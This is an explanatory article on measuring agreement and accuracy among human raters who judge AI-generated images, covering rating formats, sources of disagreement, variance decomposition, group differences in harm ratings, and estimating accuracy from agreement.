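Kendall's W measures how similar several raters' rankings are, from 0 for no overall similarity to 1 for identical rankings. With five raters, the study's two W values correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62 between pairs of experts. For the other two measures, the researchers converted each expert's scores into choices. A painting that an expert scored 4 beat one that the same expert scored 3, and equal scores counted as a tie.

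On all three measures, experts agreed more when choosing between paintings than when scoring them, but the gap in Kendall's W exaggerates the advantage of a single choice over a single score. The researchers used Elo, the chess rating system, to turn each expert's choices into a ranking. For each quality, an expert judged each painting in about 24 comparisons but scored it only once, and combining 24 judgements leaves much less noise than a single score. The kappas compare single choices and show a smaller gap, though it still favours choices in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

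Harshness cannot explain the rest, because it hardly affects how an expert ranks the paintings. A more likely cause is that some experts use only a few points of the scale. The share of scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. An expert who mostly uses two scores rates many paintings the same, even when a direct comparison would reveal a preference. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they made their choices, which the researchers listed as a limitation.

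The advantage of choices probably also depended on what the experts judged. It was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for colour. A general impression is hard to place on a scale, whereas raters comparing a generated image with its prompt have a fairly definite list of things to check. The set of paintings also deliberately included good, medium and poor work, so many pairs had a clear winner.

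The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wiles and colleagues compared alpha for scores with alpha for choices, whereas the painting study converted experts' scores into choices and found that the same experts agreed more when they chose directly. Agreement on those direct choices was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, which is lower than any of the 12 side-by-side values from Wiles and colleagues.

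Comparisons also took the experts much longer than scores, about 108 hours versus 7. With a fixed budget, a researcher could collect one comparison-based ranking or scores from many more raters, and the agreement figures above do not show which is better.

### Formats fitted to the fault

Eldesokey and colleagues tested whether different faults need different formats. The same six raters, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, used every format, so differences between groups of raters could not affect the comparison. Each test used 30 prompts and images from three recent open models, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo.

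| What raters judged | Format | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual defects | 1 to 5 scale | 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| Visual defects | Painting over defects | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Text in the image | Yes/no | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.75 |
| Text in the image | 1 to 5 scale | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Text in the image | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Landmarks, styles, named entities | Yes/no | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.68 |
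| Landmarks, styles, named entities | Yes/no with reference images | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Landmarks, styles, named entities | Scale with reference images | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.72 |

The more tailored format had the higher alpha in every test. The researchers started with 20 prompts per test and increased the number to 30 because the estimates were not stable. They reported that the larger sample clearly separated the intervals of competing formats, but some of the intervals in the table still overlap. Extending a sample after looking at the results can also make a difference seem more certain than it is.

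#### Visual defects

The rise from 0.39 to 0.82 is the largest in the study and the hardest to interpret. The scale measured realism and the absence of defects, while painting measured how much of the image was painted over. That share is usually tiny, and in the researchers' later evaluation of four models it averaged between 0.2% and 0.5%.

When raters paint over the defects in an image, a few images with large defects can dominate alpha, because alpha squares the differences between painted areas. Suppose two raters paint ten images. On the first, one rater paints 20% of the image and the other paints 18%. On each of the other nine, one rater paints 1% and the other paints nothing. Alpha is about 0.98, even though the raters disagree about whether nine of the ten images have any defect.

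| Question put to the same data | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the image is defective? | 1.3 | 65.5 | 0.98 |
| Is there any defect? | 0.9 | 0.52 | −0.73 |

For nine of the ten images, the raters disagree about whether there is any defect, yet alpha for the painted area is still 0.98, almost entirely because of the one image with a large defect. The real data may be less extreme, but the wide interval around 0.82 suggests that the result depended heavily on which images were sampled.

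The researchers also counted extreme disagreements, defined as images whose highest and lowest scores differed by at least 40% of the possible range. The rate fell from 62.2% with the scale to 0% with painting. On a 1 to 5 scale, a difference of two points counts as extreme. With painting, the areas two raters mark must differ in size by at least 40% of the image. If one rater paints over a deformed hand that fills 2% of the image and another sees nothing wrong, they disagree completely about the defect, but their scores differ by only 2 percentage points. A rate of 0% is therefore close to guaranteed and is almost no evidence of how well the raters agree.

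Painted area also ignores location. Two raters who each cover 2% of the image get the same score even if one marks a hand and the other a face. The overlap between their painted regions would be a better measure of agreement. Eldesokey and colleagues mapped this overlap for some examples. Raters agreed on obvious defects but differed on how far a defect extended and on whether reflections or compression marks counted as defects.

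Having raters paint over faults in an image shows developers where the faults are, and raters don't have to decide how many points to deduct for an extra toe. But this method covers fewer kinds of fault. Raters have nothing to paint over when a finger is missing, for example, a weakness the researchers acknowledged. Some of the higher agreement may come from leaving such judgements out.

#### Text

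The results for text are more convincing. Raters who mark each word have a definite standard, because the prompt specifies the words. They also don't have to decide whether a small spelling or formatting error makes the whole text wrong, as they would with a yes/no question, because a formula is used to calculate the overall result from their marks.

The rate of extreme disagreement varied with the format. It was 28.75% for yes/no answers, 18.75% for the scale and 3.9% for word marking. Any disagreement on a yes/no question spans the full range, so the 28.75% means only that the six raters were unanimous on about 71% of images. A one-point difference on the scale doesn't count as extreme.

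The smaller gain in alpha is somewhat uncertain because the intervals for the scale and word marking overlap. Overlap between intervals computed from the same images doesn't settle whether the two alphas differ. Resampling the images and recalculating the difference between the alphas each time would give an interval for the difference itself.

When Eldesokey and colleagues treated each word and each gap as a separate item, alpha rose further, to 0.96. This figure measures agreement on whether a single word is right. It should not replace the 0.89 for whole images, because a benchmark that ranks images or models uses the combined score.

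Researchers could test the format more strictly by converting the word marks back into yes/no answers. An image would pass only if a rater marked every word as correct and no gap as containing extra text. They could then compare alpha for these converted answers with the 0.63 from the direct question. If it were much higher, word marking would have helped raters notice the same errors. If it were about the same, most of the gain would have come from partial credit. The painting study used this kind of conversion to make its scores and choices comparable.

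#### Landmarks, styles and named entities

Raters cannot judge whether an image shows a particular landmark if they don't know what the landmark looks like. On the plain yes/no question, 63% of answers were "unsure". When raters saw three reference images beside the generated one, this fell to 2.5%. The drop is too large to be an artifact of the agreement coefficient.

The evidence that the raters also agreed more is weaker. With yes/no answers, alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57, but the interval for the higher value lies inside the interval for the lower one. The two alphas may also cover different judgements. If "unsure" counts as a missing answer, the 0.47 comes only from the minority of cases where raters felt able to decide. The 0.57 then includes harder cases as well, so the difference between the two alphas may understate how much the references helped.

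Reference images also change the question from "Is this the landmark?" to "Does this look like these pictures?" An automatic search chose the pictures, and every rater saw the same ones. If the search returned the wrong building, all six raters might confidently agree that a correct image was wrong. Raters without an art background also sometimes could not tell whether an image matched a painter's style, even with examples.

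Any other help that all raters share can raise agreement in the same way. The annotation tool in this study can fill in answers from an AI model, labelled as AI suggestions, before the rater starts. This feature is switched off in the researchers' published example settings for word marking. A study that uses it should report this beside its alpha, because two raters who accept the same suggestion have not made independent judgements.

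## Telling rater error from real differences in judgement

Suppose four raters score two images for overall appeal on a 1 to 5 scale. A landscape gets 3, 3, 3 and 3, and a surreal portrait gets 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both images average 3, but no rater gave the portrait a 3. Two of the raters may dislike surreal art, or two may have clicked without looking. An agreement coefficient falls by the same amount in either case.

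The size of the spread in ratings is not enough to tell rater error from real differences in judgement. *MR-IQA* (2026) compared the spread of ratings in six image-quality datasets, one of generated images. The typical spread differed greatly between datasets and did not change consistently with the average score, so it is an imperfect measure of how uncertain people are. Asking raters how confident they feel has limits too. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), some raters were highly confident in judgements that the others did not share.

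### What each cause looks like in the data

| Cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Very fast answers, or the same answer every time | Images with an obvious answer; repeated images |
| Vague question | Raters are consistent but follow different readings of the question | Ask raters how they understood it |
| Missing knowledge | Many "unsure" answers, or errors on one kind of image | Compare with informed raters |
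| Different use of the scale | One rater scores nearly every image higher, or uses only a few points | Compare raters' averages and spreads |
| Personal taste | A rater differs from the others on particular images, and does so again later | Repeated images |
| Differences between groups | Raters agree more within a group than across groups | Compare agreement within and between groups |

These patterns overlap. A rater who mistakes one landmark for another will probably repeat the mistake a month later, so an error caused by missing knowledge can look like a difference in taste.

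Inattention is also hard to detect. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) asked people how harmful they found generated images, and included five harmless images, such as a photo of an Irish dog, as attention checks. A careless worker who always clicks "Not at all harmful" passes all five. The researchers therefore also flagged people who gave that answer more than 35 times in about 55 images. This rule can also flag attentive people who find few images harmful, so the researchers checked each flagged person's comments and response times before excluding anyone.

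Even a simple question can be vague. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed 173 people partly coloured line drawings and asked what colour the object was. When 20% of an object was coloured, about 70% of the answers were "white" and nearly all the rest named the colour. The participants also said how much of an object must be coloured before it counts as that colour. Their answers averaged 60% (with a standard deviation of 23 points) when they were asked before seeing the drawings, and 52% when they were asked afterwards. Two attentive raters could therefore disagree about whether a pale, patchy apple matches the prompt "a red apple".

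Raters may also disagree because they have different purposes in mind. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024), nine people rated images for 1,338 prompts on a 1 to 4 scale. For each prompt, three people judged the images as phone backgrounds, three as illustrations for slides and three as T-shirt graphics. One image of a hedgehog received 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background but 4, 3 and 3 as a T-shirt graphic. Raters who are asked only whether an image is good have to choose a purpose themselves.

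Raters still disagreed when told the purpose. Krippendorff's alpha between one rater and the average of the others was 0.35 for phone backgrounds, 0.44 for slides and 0.45 for T-shirts. Alpha between the average ratings for two different purposes ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. Averages usually agree better than single ratings, so the low values between purposes suggest that purpose affected the ratings. But different people rated each prompt for each purpose, so some of the difference may come from the people.

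### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can measure noise by showing raters some of the images again, mixed in with others. Suppose four raters first score a portrait 1, 1, 5 and 5. If they give the same scores the second time, their disagreement is stable. If they give 5, 1, 5 and 1, two of them have reversed their scores, as we would expect from random clicking.

Half the average squared change in raters' scores between rounds estimates the variance due to noise. It is 0 if nobody changes their score and (16 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4/2 = 4 if two raters reverse theirs. The portrait's scores have a variance of 4 in both rounds, so noise accounts for none of the spread in the first case and all of it in the second.

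Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 varied photographs twice on a 1 to 7 scale. The differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91, which implies that the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 0.64 points (0.91/√2).

People might remember a rating and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. To test this, Pombo and colleagues gave every photograph a person's name and later asked for a rating from the name alone. The participants remembered their ratings poorly, and the researchers estimated that the 0.91 would have been 1.00 without memory. Memory was a serious problem when people rated a single image repeatedly, but it had little effect when they rated nine or more images. When the pictures were very similar ellipses, ratings also depended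 on the order of presentation. Researchers who repeat images from the same prompt should therefore shuffle them and put other images in between.

A longer gap between rounds makes raters less likely to remember their earlier ratings, but it also gives their standards time to change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of three disability organisations rated how well generated images portrayed their communities. One of them, from a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, rated some of the images again after six months. Quadratic weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most changes were by one point. The researchers found that the ratings changed because the rater had become more or less sensitive to particular errors, not because the images were ambiguous.

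Quadratic weighted kappa is close to an intraclass correlation, so 0.54 means that roughly 46% of the variance in this person's ratings was not stable over six months. Two people with identical views and the same instability would agree at only about 0.54, which means that a kappa of 0.5 between two raters on a question like this would be almost as high as their own consistency allows. This is one rater's result, though, and some of the instability is a slow change of standards that would not affect a study completed in a week.

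A useful estimate of raters' self-consistency also needs enough repeats. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, three raters each saw three items twice and gave the same answer both times in eight of the nine cases (89%). With so few repeats, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to almost 100%.

Noise can be separated from stable differences in judgement by having raters judge the same items more than once, then comparing each rater's agreement with themselves to the agreement between raters. Kramer and colleagues did this for judgements of unfamiliar faces. If all raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation between raters gives the proportion of variance due to shared judgement. The correlation between a rater's repeated ratings gives that proportion plus any due to stable personal differences, and the remaining variance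 is noise.

| Trait | Correlation with self | Correlation with others | Shared | Stable but personal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.87 | 0.79 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.37 | 37% | 25% | 38% |

More careful rating could remove most of the disagreement about gender, but a large part of the disagreement about dominance would remain. These correlations don't reflect differences in how harshly raters score.

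### Splitting the variance

If several raters score the same images twice, researchers can divide the variance into four main parts:

rating = overall average + image + rater + rater-by-image + residual

The image part (quality) and the rater part (harshness) are the same as in the intraclass correlation. The rater-by-image part is how much more or less a rater likes a particular image than the other ratings would predict. The residual is what changes when the same rater rates the same image again.

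With only one round of ratings, you can't separate the rater-by-image variance from the residual. If one rater gives an image 1 and everyone else gives it 4, the 1 could be a real dislike or a slip. Having the same rater score the image again helps, because they will usually repeat the low score only if they dislike the image.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method with 95 women, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. About half rated by their own taste, and the others estimated how people in general would rate the pictures.

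| Part of the variance | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 15.9% | 17.9% | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| Rater-by-image | 46.5% | 38.2% | 25.7% | 19.2% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 10.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Residual | 22.6% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 19.6% |

Small differences between the two sessions make up the rest.

Most of the disagreement about paintings was stable. A study with one round of ratings would have found an ICC for absolute agreement of about 0.16, which looks like very poor data, but removing all the residual noise would have raised it only to 15.9/77.4, or about 0.21. For faces, the ICC would have risen from 0.45 to 0.55.

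Asking raters what other people would like hardly increased agreement on the paintings. The image part rose by only two points, and raters became less consistent with themselves, perhaps because they had little idea what others would like. Rewording a question about appeal in this way may therefore add noise without producing much more agreement.

Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) studied a large sample of Australian twins in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*. Stable differences between people accounted for 69% of the variance in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These figures combine the rater and rater-by-image variance. The researchers excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, which removes noise and makes the stable share larger.

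These percentages may not hold for generated images. They also depend on how alike the pictures are, so Leder and colleagues picked paintings that varied in appeal.

*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that the rater part is ambiguous. A person who gives high scores may like everything more, or may just use the top of the scale. A large rater-by-image part can come from taste, but also from lasting gaps in knowledge or a consistent misreading of the question, so researchers still need to ask raters for their reasons.

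Averaging hides real differences in judgement between people. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* notes that studies that combine judgements across people look only at what those people share. For abstract paintings, shared taste was a smaller part of people's judgements than individual taste.

### Comparing two pools of raters

Researchers may want to know whether two pools of raters, such as crowd workers and experts, judge images differently. Low agreement between the pools is not enough to show this, because noisy raters disagree with everyone, including members of their own pool. The cross-replication method of Wong and colleagues takes this into account:

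1. Calculate kappa within each pool.
2. Calculate cross-kappa, which compares only pairs of raters from different pools and corrects for the agreement such pairs would reach by chance.
3. Divide cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two kappas from step 1.

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa in pool A × kappa in pool B)

A result near 1 means the two pools differ no more than would be expected from the noise within each. A result near 0 means the agreement within each pool does not extend across pools.

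Suppose three pools of two raters each answer whether ten images are offensive. The table shows how many of the two say yes.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In each pool of ten images, the two raters agree on eight and each says yes to five, so kappa within the pool is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

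All pairs of raters across pools A and B agree on six images, and half the pairs agree on the other four. Agreement is (6 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.8, so cross-kappa is 0.6 and the normalized value is 0.6/0.6 = 1. Pools A and C give opposite answers on images 3 and 10, so their agreement is 0.6, cross-kappa is 0.2, and the normalized value is 0.33. The three pools look equally reliable on their own, but C's raters have a different view of what is offensive.

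Wong and colleagues applied the method to 3.9 million judgements of facial expressions in videos, collected in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Up to two raters per city judged each video, using 30 emotion labels and an "unsure" option.

| Label | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
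| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.02, 0.13 | 0.11 | 2.15 |

Raters within each city agreed on awe almost as little as raters in different cities did, so the low cross-kappa is weak evidence of a cultural difference. For contentment, agreement was reasonable within Kuala Lumpur and within Mexico City, but raters in the two cities applied the label to different videos. A researcher with data from only one of these cities would have seen no sign of that difference.

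The method fails when agreement within a pool is close to zero, because dividing by it turns small estimation errors into large ones. This is how the normalized value for shame reached 2.15, when in theory it cannot exceed 1.

The same comparison works for crowd ratings of generated images. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters re-rate a random sample of the items, with at least two ratings per item. If the crowd workers agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, the workers may have copied each other, or the instructions may have led them to answer an easier question than the intended one.

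### Who finds a generated image harmful

Rastogi and colleagues built the DIVE dataset to test for group differences in safety ratings of generated images. Its main analysis covers 637 people from the United States and Britain in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, shown with their prompts, for harm to themselves and to others. Every image received at least 20 ratings, and some received 30 or more.

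Overall agreement was only 0.24, partly because of how the images were chosen. Each came from an earlier collection, where its submitter had called it unsafe and five trained raters had then judged it. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which those six people had disagreed. Images with two to four "unsafe" votes made up about 17% of the original collection and 53% of DIVE. The 0.24 is therefore not an estimate of agreement on ordinary generated images.

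To see how much of the disagreement demographic groups explain, the researchers divided agreement within a group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that people agree more with their own group than with others.

| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| White raters | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
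| Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black raters aged 28 to 43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black raters aged 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| East Asian raters aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Only the three ratios for Black raters remained statistically significant after correction for the number of groups tested. Even in the most cohesive group, agreement was just 0.33, so most of the disagreement is between people of the same gender, age band and ethnicity. These figures do not show how much of that disagreement is taste rather than noise.

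Groups still differed in their average scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, harm to self averaged 1.20 among Black raters and 0.77 among white raters, and 1.08 among women and 0.85 among men. The gaps were smaller for harm to others, which averaged 1.35 among Black raters and 1.15 among white raters, and 1.33 among women and 1.24 among men. The distributions overlap heavily. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for harm to self than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference.

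A rater's group is therefore a poor guide to their verdict, but a panel's make-up can still change the result for some images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that the comparison panels passed, about 5% to 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. Panels of White raters tended to miss images that the comparison panels flagged, 17 in all.

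These results probably understate how much views differ worldwide, because all the raters lived in one of two countries, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education.

### Noise to reduce or information to keep

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise and try to reduce it. Otani and colleagues improved the wording and screened workers, and Eldesokey and colleagues added reference images. Rastogi and colleagues, citing a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, object that a single "ground truth" for subjective ratings often hides valid interpretations, so they published the individual ratings with the raters' demographic groups.

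Telling rater error from a real difference in judgement depends mainly on whether attentive, informed raters could disagree without any of them being wrong. If two raters say the title on the cartoon cat's book is spelled correctly and two say it isn't, two of them are wrong, and treating the split as a range of perspectives would preserve their error. The same is true of most counting questions, and of questions about landmarks once raters know what the landmark looks like.

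When judging harm or appeal, people can react differently to an image they all see clearly. The right summary of their ratings depends on the decision. The landscape and the portrait both average 3, so the average doesn't help a company choose between them. If every user will see the same wallpaper, the company might prefer the landscape, which everyone gave a 3. If users can choose from a selection, the portrait is the better addition, since half the raters gave it a 5.

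Prompt alignment falls between these cases. Whether a bench is wooden has a right answer, but "a futuristic sculpture" has several reasonable readings. Researchers can make the prompt more precise if they are evaluating whether a model follows instructions, but if they are studying how models handle vague requests, the different readings are part of the result.

Researchers who remove raters for disagreeing with the majority may remove a minority with a consistent view, and dropping disputed images has a similar effect. But if they keep all disagreement, they may mistake careless clicking for diversity of opinion. Showing raters some images more than once helps in both cases, because researchers can then identify raters who disagree with themselves as well as with others.

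A broad panel is the wrong source of ratings for some questions. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* deliberately used one rater per community. The representative of the Kenyan organisation had spent three months on consultations, including a workshop with 16 people with vision impairments and discussions with more than 50 community members. Averaging ratings from outsiders would have measured how they think blind people should look in pictures. With one rater per community, the study could check that rater's consistency but not whether another representative would have given similar ratings.

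## Agreement and accuracy

Some questions about an image have a right answer that does not depend on the raters, such as whether it contains four apples, whether a sign matches the spelling in the prompt, or whether the image is a photograph. Anyone can check a count or a spelling by looking carefully. Looking may not be enough to tell whether an image is a photograph, so the researcher has to know where it came from.

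Questions of beauty and preference have no right answer because people have stable differences in taste. A small change of wording can also remove the right answer from a factual question. For example, many fidelity scales have annotators judge whether an image looks like a photograph, which is a matter of impression, rather than whether it is one.

### From accuracy to agreement

Suppose each rater answers a yes/no question correctly with probability a, and one rater's errors have nothing to do with another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

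expected agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two raters make errors independently and each is right with probability p, they agree on a share p² + (1 − p)² of images. This is the formula for side-by-side choices, with accuracy in place of the share who prefer the first image. Raters who are right 90% of the time agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of images, and so do raters who are right only 10% of the time. If half of the right answers are yes, kappa is 0.64 in both cases, so correcting for chance doesn't distinguish the two groups.

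A misread question can produce an accuracy of 10%. Elfatairy and colleagues asked whether the "non-wooden bench" was wooden, so the right answer for a metal bench was no. Raters who thought they had to say whether the image follows the prompt would answer yes. They would be wrong on nearly every such image while agreeing as often as careful raters do.

Low agreement is more informative about accuracy than high agreement, because two different answers to a yes/no question can't both be right. When three raters split 2 to 1, at least one of them is wrong. Elfatairy and colleagues' raters split on 15.1% of all statements, so at least 5% of their answers were wrong if every question had a right answer. They split on 29.8% of the statements that the prompt negated, which puts the minimum error rate for those statements at 10%, compared with 4% for positive statements. Misreadings may explain some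 of the difference, though images made from negated prompts may also be harder to judge.

For raters picked at random from a large pool, the agreement rate A limits their average accuracy to a range:

(1 − √(2A − 1))/2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

| Agreement | Possible average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 58% | 30% to 70% |
| 68% | 20% to 80% |
| 82% | 10% to 90% |
| 100% | 0% to 100% |

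The limits hold even if some images are harder than others, because uneven difficulty can only raise agreement for a given average accuracy. Agreement of 58% therefore rules out an average accuracy of 90%, but an average accuracy of 50% is possible at any level of agreement.

### Majority votes

Researchers often take the majority answer of three raters as the label for an image. With independent errors, the majority is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

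accuracy of the majority = a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

At a = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. At a = 0.4 it is only 35%.

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 54% | 56% | 57% | 66% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |

Adding raters helps when each is right more often than wrong. When they are usually wrong, adding raters makes the majority worse.

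Real crowds are less accurate than the table suggests because people make the same mistakes. In 2024 Sightengine, a company that sells software for detecting AI images, ran an online game in which about 2,500 players judged whether pictures were AI-generated. They were right 71% of the time. If every player had had a 71% chance of being right about each picture, independently of the other players, the majority of a large crowd would have been right about practically all of them. Instead, the majority was wrong about 20% of the pictures, and adding similar players would not have corrected those labels. The company has a commercial interest in people finding the task hard, and the image models of 2024 are out of date, but independent errors can't explain the gap between 20% and practically zero.

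People can agree more about pictures that fool them than about pictures they judge correctly. In Joe Youngblood's *Study*, a survey of American consumers, people tried to pick the AI-generated image out of a pair. For a football stadium, 75% picked correctly, so two random people would agree 63% of the time. For the Eiffel Tower, only 18% picked correctly, but two random people would agree 70% of the time.

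### Telling AI images from photographs

In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reported that US adults identified images from early Midjourney image generators as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the rate was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

If all images were equally hard and errors were independent, the expected agreement would be 59% for the early models and just over 50% for the recent ones. Suppose instead that people recognize half of the recent images 90% of the time and the other half 18% of the time. Average accuracy would still be 54%, but agreement would be 76%. A reader who saw only the 76% might think people are good at the task.

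Agreement would still add information to Das's result. If agreement were close to 50%, nearly every image would split opinion evenly, and the images would give people almost no basis for judgment. If it were much higher, most viewers would judge some images correctly and others incorrectly. A developer could then look for what the easily recognized images have in common.

Measuring skill also requires both the share of AI images that people identify and the share of photographs that they correctly call real, because someone who calls every picture AI-generated identifies all the AI images. If people can hardly distinguish current AI images from photographs, alpha will probably be lower than it was in 2023 for Otani and colleagues' question of whether an image looks AI-generated or real, however careful the raters are.

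### Items with known answers

The most direct way to estimate accuracy is to include images for which the researcher already knows the correct answer. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) used an online quiz that mixed real photographs with AI-generated images. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, and 62% were correct. People were more accurate on portraits than on landscapes.

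The 62% figure depends on the images in the quiz as well as the people who took it. A quiz with more landscapes would probably have given a lower figure for the same people. Roca and colleagues chose a mixture of easy and hard images from each generator, but the proportions differed between generators, so they warned that the error rates do not rank the generators by realism.

Known answers also let a researcher separate the two kinds of error. In *Generative AI literacy training improves intelligence analysts discrimination* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements of real and AI-generated images. Their accuracy was 72% without training, and a short course raised it by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4). The improvement came mainly from calling fewer real photographs fake. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 points, although the interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7.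 Agreement alone could not have shown this, because a course that taught everyone the same wrong rule would also have made their answers more alike.

A similar danger arises when raters see a computer's suggestion, which can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality* (Guarnera, Zangara and colleagues) found that people correctly identified AI images and photographs only 47% to 55% of the time, and that they often changed their answer to match an algorithm's suggestion even when it was wrong. Suppose raters who are right 54% of the time see a wrong suggestion on an image, and half of them adopt it regardless of their own judgment. Accuracy on that image falls to 27%, while expected agreement rises from 50% to 61%.

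Researchers can check individual raters by hiding images with known answers among the ordinary ones. A few are enough to catch someone who isn't looking, but not to measure accuracy well. If a rater gets 18 of 20 right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. The test images also need to be as hard as the rest, because a rater who correctly counts two dogs may still miscount eleven birds.

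### Pairs with one correct image

Annotators comparing two images side by side usually choose the one they prefer, but researchers can build pairs in which one image is correct. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* did this to test whether automatic evaluators favour images that look typical. For a prompt describing a bird near exactly two pebbles, for example, the correct image might show a penguin with two pebbles, while the wrong one shows a robin, a more typical bird, with a different number.

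The researchers wrote a separate description for each image and used image models to generate the image from it. Two vision-language models then scored every image from 1 to 10 against its own description, and a pair stayed in the set only if both images received at least 8 from both models. This left 45,400 pairs. Six people judged 900 of them and were told to ignore beauty and typicality and consider only the match with the prompt.

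| Subject of the pairs | Majority picked the correct image | Mean weighted kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 91% | 0.71 |
| People | 86% | 0.65 |
| Objects | 82% | 0.69 |

The raters agreed slightly more about objects than about people, but the majority was right less often about objects. With 300 pairs per subject, the differences are too small to establish that agreement and accuracy really rank the two subjects in opposite order. Still, a higher kappa did not guarantee higher accuracy.

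Some of the raters' apparent errors may be errors in the answer key, since the key depends on the two models that filtered the images. A trained person checked 900 images, half of which the filters had accepted, and disagreed with the filters on 14%. The published rates imply that this person rejected about 12% of the accepted images. Rejecting an image does not always reverse the right answer, because the other image in the pair may be worse, and the checker may have been wrong. Still, raters who score 82% against this key could be right more than 82% of the time.

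### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

With at least three raters, agreement rates can reveal each rater's accuracy under strict assumptions. If two raters with accuracies a and b make independent errors, they agree with probability A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This rearranges to

2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three raters have three agreement rates, one for each pair, and three unknown accuracies, so the equations can be solved. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of images, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of 2A − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For rater 1,

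(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so 2a − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, and rater 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. If it is 90%, the other two are right 80% and 70% of the time. If it is 10%, they are right 20% and 30% of the time. Nothing in the answers distinguishes these solutions, so the researcher has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, which handles any number of raters and categories. It also allows a rater to make one kind of error more often than another, such as missing defects more often than imagining them. The method works as follows:

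1. Take the majority answer for each image as a provisional key.
2. Use the key to estimate each rater's error rates and how common each right answer is.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every image, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

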